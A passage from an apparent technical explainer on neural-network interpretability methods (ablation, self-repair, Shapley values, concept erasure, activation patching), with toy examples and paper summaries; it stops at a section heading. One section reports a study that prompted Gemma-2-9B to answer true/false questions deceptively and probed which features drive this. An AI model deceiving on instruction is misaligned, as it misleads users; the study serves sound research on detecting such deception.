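Now suppose the output is 1 only when the sum reaches 2. On ordinary inputs, this network has the same activations and answers as before. But replacing one copy with 0 or 0.5 now reduces accuracy to 50%, while replacing it with 1 leaves accuracy unchanged. No replacement value leaves accuracy unchanged in both networks, and we can't tell from their behaviour on ordinary inputs which one we have.

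Han and colleagues compared three replacement values in Qwen2.5-32B, each time ablating the top 0.1% of units for a task. Each cell gives the average accuracy loss in percentage points, first on other tasks in the same domain, then on tasks in other domains.

| Domain | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
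| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

All three methods did more damage within the domain than outside it, which supports the paper's main claim that the domains rely on largely different units. But the size of the damage varied greatly between methods. For physical reasoning, the counterfactual loss was about eight times the mean-ablation loss. Formal reasoning was damaged most under counterfactual and mean ablation, while language was damaged most under zero ablation.

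Han and colleagues expected counterfactual ablation to do the most damage because it gives the model misleading information, as in the last row of the two-copy table. Their way of choosing units probably also contributed. They ranked units by a quick estimate of the effect of counterfactual replacement, which favoured units where that effect is large.

### Important units that look idle

Zeroing either unit of the two-copy network alone doesn't reduce performance, because the other unit carries the same information. An experimenter who ablated the units only one at a time might conclude that neither matters. They have to ablate both together to see the effect.

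A later part of the network may also compensate for an ablation by changing its output. Rushing and Nanda call this self-repair, and they credit its discovery to a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues, who called it backup behaviour. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another to compensate, even in models trained without dropout, which trains a network to cope with missing units.

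Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair after ablating single attention heads on ordinary text. A transformer adds up the outputs of its components, rescales the sum, and converts it into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The direct effect of a head is the part of the correct token's logit that comes straight from that head's output. If no later component responded to the head, ablating it would change the logit by exactly the change in its direct effect. Rushing and Nanda therefore define

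self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect.

For example, suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and resample ablation reduces that effect to about zero. If the correct token's logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

They measured self-repair over a million tokens in Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters. It was common among heads in the later layers and appeared in other families of models. It was usually incomplete, so ablating a head still lowered the correct token's logit a little. It also varied widely from token to token, and sometimes exceeded the head's original direct effect, so the logit rose after the ablation.

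Some of the repair came from the rescaling step. The model divides the summed outputs by a number S that grows with their overall size. Removing a head's output usually makes the sum smaller, because the head tends to point in the same direction as the other components. The new divisor S′ is then smaller than S, which magnifies what remains. For a head in the last layer with no other components after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

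change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, so the 2% change in scale repairs 0.19 of the 0.5. If S/S′ were 1.06, the logit would rise by 0.07. In this simple case, the new divisor scales every token's logit by the same factor, so it cannot change which token ranks first, and measuring accuracy would not detect this part of the repair.

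Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to rescaling. Another mechanism involves feedforward units that normally cancel part of what earlier components have written, but cancel less when a head's output is missing. A few of these units account for most of this effect on a given prompt, but they differ between prompts, so the experimenter cannot simply ablate a fixed list of them along with the head.

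Researchers can separate a head's own contribution from later compensation by freezing the later components at their original outputs while ablating the head, or by ablating larger groups of heads. *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, which studies how language models recover when part of the input is corrupted, disables random sets of four, six or all eight heads in a layer, with three draws for each size. Suppose recovery depends on two heads in the layer that can replace each other. A random set of four includes both only 21% of the time, so all three draws miss the pair about half the time. A set of six includes both 54% of the time, and disabling all eight always does.

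### Uninformative units that look important

The opposite error occurs when a unit carries no information about the task variable but replacing its activation disrupts the computation. Suppose that one unit copies a binary label and another always has an activation of 1. The network outputs 1 when their sum is at least 1.5, so it is always right. The constant unit carries no information, but if it is set to 0, the sum never reaches 1.5 and accuracy falls to 50%. Replacing its activation with its mean, or with its value on another input, changes nothing.

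Amjad and colleagues may have encountered this problem in a network trained on CIFAR-10. In one layer, more than half the units had an entropy of zero when sorted into "off" and "on", yet setting them to zero made classification worse. These units must have been on for every image. Amjad and colleagues suggest that their varying levels of activation carried information that two bins could not capture. Alternatively, later units may simply have relied on a steady input, as in the constant-unit example. Mean ablation could help distinguish these explanations because it keeps the average input and removes the variation.

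Han and colleagues avoided zero ablation in their main experiments because zero can lie outside a unit's normal range. But other replacement values also cause disturbances. Rushing and Nanda examined one head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. The divisor S fell on all of these tokens under zero ablation, on 98.75% under mean ablation, and on 90.66% under resample ablation.

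Even if each activation is within its normal range, the combination may never occur on a real input. Suppose that a network has three units, where K is a random bit unrelated to the label T:

- u₁ = K
- u₂ = K
- u₃ = T

The output is 1 when an odd number of the units are 1, so u₁ and u₂ cancel and the output equals T. Neither u₁ nor u₂ carries any information about T, and leaving either or both out of the recorded activations loses none. But replacing u₁ with a fixed value, or with its value on a random input, reduces accuracy to 50% because the two units no longer cancel. If the experimenter replaces both units with their values from the same random input, they still cancel and accuracy stays at 100%, but if the values come from separate random inputs, accuracy falls to 50%. So both ways of choosing replacements are worth trying when testing a group of units with resample ablation.

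### Ranking units by information and then ablating them

If the informative units are the ones a network depends on, ablating them should do the most damage. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos and colleagues (2018) tested a related idea using class selectivity, which measures how much more strongly a unit responds to one class than to the others, and found that it was a poor predictor of a unit's importance to the network. Amjad and colleagues report that Morcos and colleagues drew the same conclusion about the mutual information between a unit and the class.

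Amjad and colleagues re-examined this with cumulative ablation. They ranked units by an information measure, set them to zero one after another, and recorded the error as the number of ablated units grew. For each ranking, they tried starting from the lowest units and from the highest, and compared both with a random order. They preferred this to ablating single units because removing one often has almost no effect in networks with many redundant units. For each setting, they trained 50 networks from different random starts on MNIST, 50 on FashionMNIST (a similar collection of clothing images), and 35 on CIFAR-10.

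One of their MNIST networks had two hidden layers of 100 ReLU units and was trained with dropout. Compared with ablating 80 random units in the first layer, ablating the 80 with the least mutual information left accuracy 21.9 percentage points higher, and ablating the 80 with the most left it 47.4 points lower. So mutual information was a useful guide to importance in this layer. In the second layer, the order of ablation made little difference, and removing the 50 lowest-ranked units had a negligible effect. They attribute this to redundancy.

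They then ranked the units of both layers together. In the networks trained with dropout, ablating the lowest-ranked units was now much worse than ablating random ones. When units were ranked by entropy, the difference was 51.2 points after 101 units were ablated. Ranking by mutual information also did worse than random.

This happened because most units in the first layer carried less information about the class than any unit in the second. A joint ranking therefore removes the first layer almost completely before touching the second, and the second layer depends on the first for its input. An invented example with two units in each layer shows the reversal:

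| Unit | Information alone (bits) | Loss of accuracy when ablated (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, unit a | 0.1 | 10 |
| Layer 1, unit b | 0.2 | 20 |
| Layer 2, unit c | 0.5 | 1 |
| Layer 2, unit d | 0.6 | 2 |

Within each layer, the more informative unit matters more. Across all four units, the correlation between information and importance is negative, because the second layer's units are more informative but less necessary. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Amjad and colleagues argue that the paradox reconciles their results with those of Morcos and colleagues. Total information about the class cannot rise from one layer to the next, so they take the higher single-unit values in later layers as a sign of more redundancy.

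The positive correlation within layers was weak or inconsistent in networks with sigmoid units, which map any sum to a value between 0 and 1, and in networks trained with batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training. In a small FashionMNIST network trained with dropout, removing the least selective units of the first layer did more damage than removing random ones. In the first layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, removing the least informative units did at least as much damage as removing the most informative, which Amjad and colleagues read as a possible sign of synergy.

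The shape of the error curves can suggest how a layer stores information. In the fourth layer of one CIFAR-10 network, the top 100 of 500 units were enough for full performance, but about 250 had to be removed before the network stopped classifying. If only the top 100 had carried the information, removing them should have been enough to stop it. In the third layer, by contrast, about 70 units were both sufficient and necessary as a group.

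Cumulative ablation needs information estimates only for single units, not for combinations, so it takes much less computation than partial information decomposition. It can still give a misleading ranking. In the three-unit layer whose output is h₁ xor h₂, the unused unit h₃ has the most information alone. Removing the most informative unit first therefore has no effect on performance, while removing the least informative unit first reduces the network to chance. From this pattern, the experimenter could at least tell that the single-unit values were incomplete.

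### Ranking attention heads by synergy

*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) used the synergy scores mentioned earlier to rank attention heads in models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, and expert modules in DeepSeek V2 Lite. Each model answered 60 prompts, from correcting grammar to comforting a grieving friend, generating 100 tokens per answer.

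For every pair of components, they decomposed the information that the current sizes of the two outputs carry about the next sizes. They kept two parts, the synergy that remains synergy at the next step and the redundancy that remains redundancy. They averaged each part over all the pairs that include a given head, ranked the heads on both averages, and scored each head by the difference between its two ranks. A head with a high score therefore has more synergy and less redundancy with other heads than most.

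They tested the ranking in two ways. In the first test, they deactivated components one after another, starting with the most synergistic, and measured the KL divergence between the original and ablated models' next-token probabilities. Both models received the text the original model had generated, so an early difference could not grow by making their answers diverge. In all four models they tested, this order changed the predictions more than the five random orders used for comparison.

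The second test added random noise to the weights of the top 25% of heads and measured accuracy on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Accuracy fell most when the noise was added to synergistic heads, less when it was added to random heads, and least when it was added to redundant heads.

They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B further on mathematics while updating only half of its heads. With reinforcement learning, updating the most synergistic half gave better results than updating a random half (by about 1.4 standard deviations) or the most redundant half (by about 5.0), with five runs for each method. With supervised training on worked solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

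These experiments show that the ranking identifies heads that matter, but it is less clear that they matter because of synergy. The most synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, and the paper does not describe choosing its random heads from the same layers. The result might therefore occur because the middle layers are more sensitive to damage for some other reason. Amjad and colleagues found this problem with rankings across layers. Comparing synergistic and redundant heads within each layer would remedy it.

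The score covers only pairs of heads, and it measures information about their own future activity rather than about the answer to a problem. Riedl and Rosas also note that the study used the smaller of the single-source values as the redundancy. Under this rule, two independent heads that each determined only their own next value would have positive synergy, as do the units that record the independent bits A and B. A high score may therefore partly reflect how predictable a head is from its own past.

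### Shapley shares of performance

Ablating units one at a time misses redundancy, and ablating them cumulatively gives results that depend on the order. The Shapley value averages over all orders. It can divide performance among units just as it divides information, except that the quantity measured is how well the network performs with only some units intact.

Let v(S) be the network's accuracy when the units in S work normally and all the others are ablated. If we restore the units one at a time, each unit's contribution is the change in v when we restore it. Its Shapley share is its average contribution over all possible orders, and the shares add up to the difference in accuracy between the intact network and the fully ablated one. A share can be negative, because restoring a unit may lower accuracy on average.

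With every unit in the three-unit layer set to zero, the network always outputs 0 and is right half the time. Restoring h₁ or h₂ alone leaves accuracy at 50%, restoring both raises it to 100%, and restoring h₃ never changes it. Whichever of h₁ and h₂ is restored second therefore adds all 50 percentage points. Each is second in half of the possible orders, so their shares are 25 points each and h₃'s is 0. In contrast, h₃ had the largest Shapley share of information.

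The two identical copies also get 25 points each, because with zero ablation, whichever copy is restored first contributes the full 50 points. This is an improvement on single-unit ablation, which found no effect for either copy. But the shares are the same whether either unit alone is enough or the network needs both, so a report of Shapley shares should also include the results for each unit working alone.

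Alon Keinan, Eytan Ruppin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2004 as multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis. They applied it to a model of a nervous system and to data from experiments that temporarily deactivated parts of real brains. In 2020, Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou adapted it to large artificial networks under the name Neuron Shapley. They reported that removing the 30 highest-valued filters (groups of units that apply the same weights across an image) destroyed the accuracy of Inception-v3, an image classifier.

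As with information, an exact calculation needs every subset of units, and here each subset requires a run through the whole test set. Sampling requires fewer runs. The experimenter draws a random order, restores the units one by one in that order, and records each unit's contribution. For the 20-unit digit classifier, one order takes 20 runs after the initial run with all units ablated, and gives one sample for every unit.

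For h₁ in the three-unit layer, each sample is either 0 or 50 points with equal probability, so its standard deviation is 25 points. After 100 orders, the standard error is 2.5 points, and after 10,000 it is 0.25. In a model with hundreds of thousands of units, even one complete order takes a lot of compute. Ghorbani and Zou save time by removing units from the intact network, stopping once performance collapses, and treating the remaining contributions as zero. They also take more samples for units that might be among the most important and fewer for those that clearly are not.

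The replacement value can still distort the results after averaging over orders. In a typical order, half of the contributions are measured in networks with more than half of the units ablated, which may behave very differently from the intact network. With zero ablation, the two cancelling units u₁ and u₂ get 8.3 points each and u₃ gets 33.3, although u₃ carries all the information about the label and gives perfect accuracy when the other two are zero.

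## Erasing decoded information to test whether it is used

Erasure edits the activations of a whole layer so that a probe can no longer read the task variable from them, while changing as little else as possible. The network then finishes its computation on the edited activations. This is more targeted than ablating a unit, which removes everything the unit carries, whether or not it relates to the variable. If the output gets worse, the network was probably using something the edit removed. The test does not show which units carry the information, because it can be spread over any number of them.

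### Iterative null-space projection

For a two-valued label, a linear probe's weighted sum w·x depends only on the component of the activations x along the weight vector w. Subtracting that component gives

x′ = x − (w·x / w·w) w.

The weighted sum is now zero for every input, so the probe gives every input the same label. But a new probe, trained on the edited activations, may still decode the label from another direction. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore repeat the training and editing until no new linear probe does better than always predicting the most common label. This method is called iterative null-space projection (INLP) because each edit projects the activations onto the probe's null space, the set of vectors for which the weighted sum is zero.

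In a small example, the label Y is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and two units carry it with independent Gaussian noise. The first is x₁ = Y + noise with variance 1, and the second is x₂ = Y + noise with variance 4. The best linear probe has direction (4, 1), which gives the less noisy unit more weight, and it is right 87% of the time. Removing this direction leaves the combination x₁ − 4x₂, which still contains −3Y, so a new probe is right about 65% of the time. A second round removes that direction too, which leaves nothing of the layer because it has only two units.

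Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on vectors for words with strong male or female associations. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart fell from 100% to 49.3%. A small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%, as they expected, because INLP is only designed to prevent linear classification.

INLP can also remove more than it needs to. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one projection, along the difference between the class means, protected against linear readers about as well as INLP's 35 rounds and changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours. *Shielded Representations* (2023) adds that every projection shrinks the activations, so enough rounds would reduce them to zero.

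### Least-squares erasure

*LEACE* (2023) explains why a single projection can be enough. It proves that linear readers can do no better than a constant prediction exactly when every class has the same mean activation, or equivalently when every unit has zero covariance with the label. Equal means are sufficient because, for cross-entropy and other convex losses, a linear reader's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class's mean activation. If all the classes have the same mean, always giving the reader's prediction at that mean does at least as well.

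An eraser therefore only has to make the class means equal. Least-squares concept erasure, the method that gives the paper its name, does this with the smallest possible mean squared change to the activations, among all edits that consist of a linear map plus a constant. It first whitens the activations, which makes their variance equal in all directions. It then projects out the directions that covary with the label, and finally reverses the whitening. For a two-valued label, the formula reduces to

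x′ = x − [cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / cᵀΣ⁻¹c] c,

where μ is the mean activation, Σ is the covariance matrix of the units, and c lists each unit's covariance with the label. No iteration is necessary.

In the two-unit example, c is (1, 1) and the term in brackets is 0.8x₁ + 0.2x₂. Subtracting it from both units leaves 0.2(x₁ − x₂) in the first and 0.8(x₂ − x₁) in the second, and Y cancels in both.

| Method | Directions removed | Mean squared change |
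|---|---|---|
| INLP, two rounds | 2 | 7.0 |
| Projection along the difference in means | 1 | 4.5 |
| Least-squares erasure | 1 | 3.6 |

If the units are uncorrelated and have zero mean and unit variance, whitening changes nothing. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that in this case, a common way of deleting a concept by steering a model's activations is the same as least-squares erasure.

### Amnesic probing

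In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to find out which grammatical properties BERT uses to predict words. They erased each property from the final layer, which has 768 activations per token, and passed the result to the part of BERT that predicts the word. In their first experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so its accuracy without erasure was about 94%. As a control, they removed as many random directions as INLP had removed.

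| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Word accuracy, random directions removed | Word accuracy, property erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0% | 11.4% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5% | 13.2% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3% | 31.8% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5% | 86.1% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
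| Phrase start | 36 | 85.1% | 59.3% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| Phrase end | 22 | 83.1% | 58.5% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Erasing coarse part-of-speech information lowered word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing 264 random directions lowered it by fewer than five. The word-prediction layer must therefore depend on something in the erased directions. Probes could also decode phrase boundaries well, but erasing them did not lower accuracy. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use this information in earlier layers.

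The 87-point loss for dependency labels is much weaker evidence than it appears. INLP removed 738 of the 768 directions, and removing that many at random caused an 82-point loss.

Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy did not correlate with a property's importance (p = 0.871). This finding is fragile because a probe for named entities can reach 86% accuracy by always giving the most common label. If we rank the six properties by how far the probe exceeds that baseline, the rank correlation with the loss in word accuracy rises from about −0.09 to 0.77. Neither value is statistically significant, since significance with six properties requires about 0.89. The losses also follow exactly the same order as the number of directions removed, so they are a poor measure of relative importance. Elazar and colleagues decline to rank the properties for a similar reason. Their result for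 phrase boundaries is more convincing, because one clear counterexample refutes the idea that a network must use whatever a probe can read.

They repeated the experiment with the target word hidden, as it usually is in BERT's training. Accuracy was about 57% before any erasure. Erasing coarse part of speech lowered it to 33.3%, while erasing random directions lowered it only to 54.6%. Erasing part of speech reduced accuracy from 78.0% to 4.3% for conjunctions, but only from 42.9% to 34.3% for nouns. Predictions such as "and", "of" and "a" became "rotate", "say" and "final". We would expect this pattern if the edit had removed part of speech and not merely degraded BERT in general. Erasing phrase boundaries now lowered accuracy slightly more than the random control did, by 0.6 points for starts and 1.1 for ends, so whether BERT seems to use them depends on whether the target word is hidden.

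In a second control, Elazar and colleagues tested whether the edit had removed more than the intended property. They gave the correct labels back to the model as extra inputs and retrained its output layer. Accuracy returned to near or above its original level for every property except dependency labels, where it reached only 73.8%. A full recovery is consistent with a precise edit, but they acknowledge that the labels might also help the model compensate for losing unrelated information.

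Later layers can also recover a property that was erased from an earlier one. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points of accuracy. *LEACE* therefore proposes "concept scrubbing", which applies its eraser to every layer in turn.

### Completeness and selectivity

The result of an erasure test is easy to interpret only if the edit is complete (it removes all usable information about the target property) and selective (it leaves other properties unchanged). In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured both conditions with validation probes trained on different data from the probes that guide the edit.

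After a perfectly complete erasure, a validation probe should give all k values of the target property the same probability. Canby and colleagues define

completeness = 1 − [k/(k − 1)] × distance from uniform,

where the distance is total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Suppose that a validation probe still gives "singular" a probability of 0.8 and "plural" 0.2. The distance from uniform is 0.3, so completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4.

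Selectivity measures how little an edit changes the predictions for another property. If a validation probe for that property assigns one of two values a probability of 0.9 before the edit and 0.8 afterwards, the distance between the predictions is 0.1. The largest possible distance here is 0.9, so the selectivity is 1 − 0.1/0.9 = 0.89. The edit's reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, 0.55 in this case.

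Canby and colleagues tested several methods on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb must agree with "boy". The target property was the grammatical number of the subject, and the other property was the grammatical number of the noun just before the gap. The two usually match in ordinary text, so a probe for one can partly rely on the other. They therefore trained their validation probes on a subset of sentences in which the two were independent.

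| Method, final layer | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE (another linear eraser) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep (linear, switches the value) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM (nonlinear, switches the value) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but pushes the activations across the classifiers' boundaries, so that a singular subject looks plural. Its much higher completeness than INLP's may partly reflect how Canby and colleagues measured it. No English sentence has a subject without a number, so a validation probe has not been trained on activations like the ones that erasure produces, and its predictions for them may be unreliable. Canby and colleagues think that this lack of natural examples explains the low scores for erasure.

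Training a new probe on the edited activations is worthwhile. If the probe succeeds on held-out data, the activations still contain information about the property. The network may be unable to use that information, because its later weights are fixed, whereas the probe's weights were fitted to the edited activations.

A stronger eraser can improve completeness but reduce selectivity. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that a more powerful edit may do more damage to properties other than the target, which makes it harder to attribute a change in behaviour to the target property. Canby and colleagues found that the nonlinear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep in the last three layers.

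Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, also caution that a probe's boundary between singular and plural may not be the one the model uses. They therefore move the activations, without a probe, in the direction that most increases the model's preference for "are" over "is". This method is well suited to controlling a model but less useful for testing whether the model relies on the subject's number. At the final layer, it adds a multiple of the difference between the two verbs' output weights to the activations, which would favour "are" even if the activations contained no information about number.

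### A false negative in the three-unit layer

The three-unit layer from earlier shows how an incomplete erasure can mislead. In that layer, h₁ is the unrelated bit K, h₂ is K xor T, and h₃ is a copy of T that is wrong 10% of the time. The network computes T exactly as h₁ xor h₂ and ignores h₃.

The covariance with T is zero for h₁ and h₂, which are each independent of T, and 0.2 for h₃. The units are uncorrelated with one another and each has a variance of 0.25, so erasing T from this layer by least squares changes only h₃, replacing it with its mean of 0.5. INLP with cross-entropy probes would also remove only h₃.

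After the edit, no linear probe can predict T with a lower cross-entropy than a probe that ignores the activations, and K can still be read perfectly from h₁. By these checks the erasure is complete and selective. The network computes T from h₁ and h₂ on every image, but an experimenter might conclude that it does not use information about T, because its output is still always right.

A nonlinear probe would expose the mistake by computing h₁ xor h₂ from the edited activations. Erasure supports the conclusion that the network does not use the information only if no function the rest of the network could compute would recover it. Those functions include xor, which a later layer of ReLU units can compute.

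There is more than one way to erase T completely here. If h₃ is constant and we also replace h₂ with a random bit, no reader can recover T, and the network's accuracy falls to 50%. Replacing h₁ instead has the same effect on T and on accuracy. Replacing h₂ leaves K readable from h₁, but replacing h₁ destroys all information about K, because K xor T on its own is independent of K. Which edit is more selective therefore depends on whether the experimenter wants to preserve K.

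### A false positive from a correlated property

Now suppose a network classifies numerals as having thick or thin strokes. As in the earlier example, 90% of even numerals have thick strokes and 90% of odd ones have thin strokes. One unit, u₁, is 1 for even numerals, and another, u₂, is 1 for thick strokes. The network's output depends only on whether u₂ is above a threshold.

To erase parity, INLP first removes u₁, which predicts it perfectly. The next probe predicts parity from u₂ with 90% accuracy, so INLP removes u₂ as well. The network's accuracy then falls to 50%, which makes it seem that the network was using parity. If the layer also has many unrelated units, removing two random directions would do little damage, so the random control would not reveal the error, but a validation probe for stroke thickness would.

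Least-squares erasure sets u₁ to 0.5 and changes u₂ to u₂ − 0.8(u₁ − 0.5). For thick strokes, u₂ is now 0.6 for even numerals and 1.4 for odd ones, and for thin strokes it is −0.4 and 0.4. A network with a threshold of 0.5 still classifies every image correctly, but one with a threshold of 0.7 misclassifies every even numeral with thick strokes, and its accuracy falls to 55%. Both networks had perfect accuracy before the edit, and neither uses parity.

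This example also shows that a threshold can still predict a label after linear erasure. The edited u₂ has a mean of 0.5 for both even and odd numerals, so a linear reader cannot use it to reduce cross-entropy. But guessing "even" whenever u₂ is above 0.5 is right 90% of the time. The guarantee covers convex losses such as cross-entropy, but not the accuracy of a threshold. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC.

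The simplest remedy is to fit the eraser on images in which parity and thickness are independent. Least-squares erasure then changes only u₁. If no such images are available, the experimenter could use SPLINCE, which *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes as an eraser that preserves the activations' covariance with a chosen label. That label could be thickness here, but the experimenter would have to suspect it in advance. SPLINCE also could not help if u₂ were the only unit, because u₂ would have to be constant for its covariance with parity to be zero.

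### Taking a truth probe apart

Even if erasing a probe's direction changes the output, the direction may combine several signals, only some of which the network uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined this possibility for a probe that distinguishes true from false statements in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They instructed the model to answer "True" or "False" deceptively and recorded its activations at layer 20.

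Tiwari and colleagues decomposed the probe using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates a layer's activations as a sum of learned directions, called features, only a few of which are active at once. They ranked the autoencoder's 16,384 features by the size of w·d, where w is the probe's weight vector and d is the feature's direction. They also ranked them by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False", which estimates how sensitive the answer is to a small change in the feature.

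The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 features, although chance would give 0.6. Tiwari and colleagues then subtracted sets of features from the activations and counted how many answers changed. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time.

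A further comparison used sets of 16 features:

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contributions to the probe, including activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Projecting out the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the direction affects the output. The first row shows that the probe can also help find the features responsible, as long as the ranking accounts for how active each feature is. The main weakness was ranking features by the probe's weights alone, because a feature can lie close to the probe's direction and still contribute almost nothing if it is rarely active.

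The comparison with random features is less informative than it looks, because most features of a sparse autoencoder are inactive on any given input, so removing 16 at random may change almost nothing. Comparing the shared features with the probe-only features is more useful, but the gap between them narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5% when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half.

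The flips also did not make the model more truthful. In one test of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and four changed the other way, and factual accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The shared features therefore influence the model's answers, but this does not show that they implement deception.

The main results come from one model, one layer and one autoencoder. The autoencoder's reconstruction had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the original activations, so some of the signal lay outside the features and could not be located by ranking them.

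### Does information become readable before it becomes causal?

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, claims that information inside a language model becomes readable during training before it influences the output. Xun tested six sizes of Pythia model, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training and on four types of task. Linear probes had an AUROC of at least 0.99 for every model at the first checkpoint, after 1,000 training steps.

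Xun tested for influence by adding the probe's direction to the activations, rather than erasing anything, and measuring the change in the correct answer's logit relative to its strongest competitor. The study compared this change with the effect of adding random directions of the same length. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the probe's direction had no detectable effect by this standard. Four of the other five showed a harmful effect, all within the first 2,000 steps. The only helpful effect was in the 12-billion-parameter model at step 8,000, and it had disappeared by step 16,000. Chance alone would produce about two detectable effects in 48 tests.

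This design cannot establish the order claimed in the paper's title. The probes were already near their maximum at the first checkpoint, so the study did not observe the information becoming readable. The probe's direction never gained a lasting influence, so the study could not show that influence came later. Xun reports that readability came first in all 11 cases in an analysis of the order of events, but included only cases whose milestones already followed the expected order. The results for both preregistered hypotheses, about how the onset changes with model size and training time, were indeterminate. A replication on two OLMo-2 models was weak by the study's own rules.

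The measurements were also coarse for the largest models. Adding the probe's direction never had an average effect above 0.016, while adding a random direction typically had an effect of 0.029 in the 6.9-billion-parameter model and 0.033 in the 12-billion-parameter model.

The results are still evidence against assuming that a direction useful for reading a variable is also useful for changing the output, but they do not show that the models ignored the information. For example, if a later unit responds only to whether a component of the activations is above some threshold, increasing a component that is already above it has no effect, but erasing that component could change the answer.

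## Swapping activations between inputs

Erasing a variable can leave a layer with activations that no real input would produce. Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one input, the donor, into a run on another, so the new value is one the network has computed. It also allows a more specific prediction than ablation or erasure. If the activation carries the task information that the output depends on, the output should change to the donor input's answer, not just get worse.

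### Three runs and a normalised effect

*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the method for non-experts, gives a simple example. A language model continues the donor input, "The Eiffel Tower is in", with "Paris" and the target input, "The Colosseum is in", with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on the donor input and stores its activations, then runs it on the target input without altering any activations, for comparison. In a third run, also on the target input, the experimenter replaces the activation at one layer and token with the stored donor activation and lets the rest of the network compute as usual.

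Let m be the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". The usual measure compares the change from patching with the whole difference between the two inputs:

normalised effect = (m after patching − m on the target) / (m on the donor − m on the target).

If m is −4 on the target, 3 on the donor and −0.5 after patching, the effect is 3.5/7 = 0.5. The model still answers "Rome", so measuring accuracy alone would miss the effect. The measure can fall below 0 or rise above 1, and it becomes unreliable when the two inputs give nearly the same m.

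*PatchLens* interprets an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. This conclusion is too strong, because the patched activation and another activation may both carry the information.

### Restoring and corrupting

Experimenters often call one input clean, because the network answers it correctly, and the other corrupted. They can copy a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient to restore the right answer, or copy a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the clean activation it replaces is necessary for that answer.

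The two tests can disagree, as in the two-copy networks discussed under ablation. Both units copy a binary label, which is 1 for the clean input and 0 for the corrupted one.

| The output is 1 when | Output after restoring one copy in the corrupted run | Output after corrupting one copy in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| at least one copy is 1 | 1 | 1 |
| both copies are 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each copy in the first network is sufficient but not necessary for an output of 1, while each copy in the second is necessary but not sufficient. An experimenter who only corrupted activations would miss both units in the first network, and one who only restored them would miss both in the second. If the clean label were 0, the two networks would swap roles, so anyone who calls a unit sufficient has to say for which answer.

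*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) uses both directions to study false answers and adds two further controls. The first takes the donor activation from a correct answer to a different prompt, to check whether any activation from a correct run would work. The second copies between two false answers to the same prompt, to measure how often a replacement changes the result when the donor activation comes from a false answer too.

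### The donor decides which unit gets the credit

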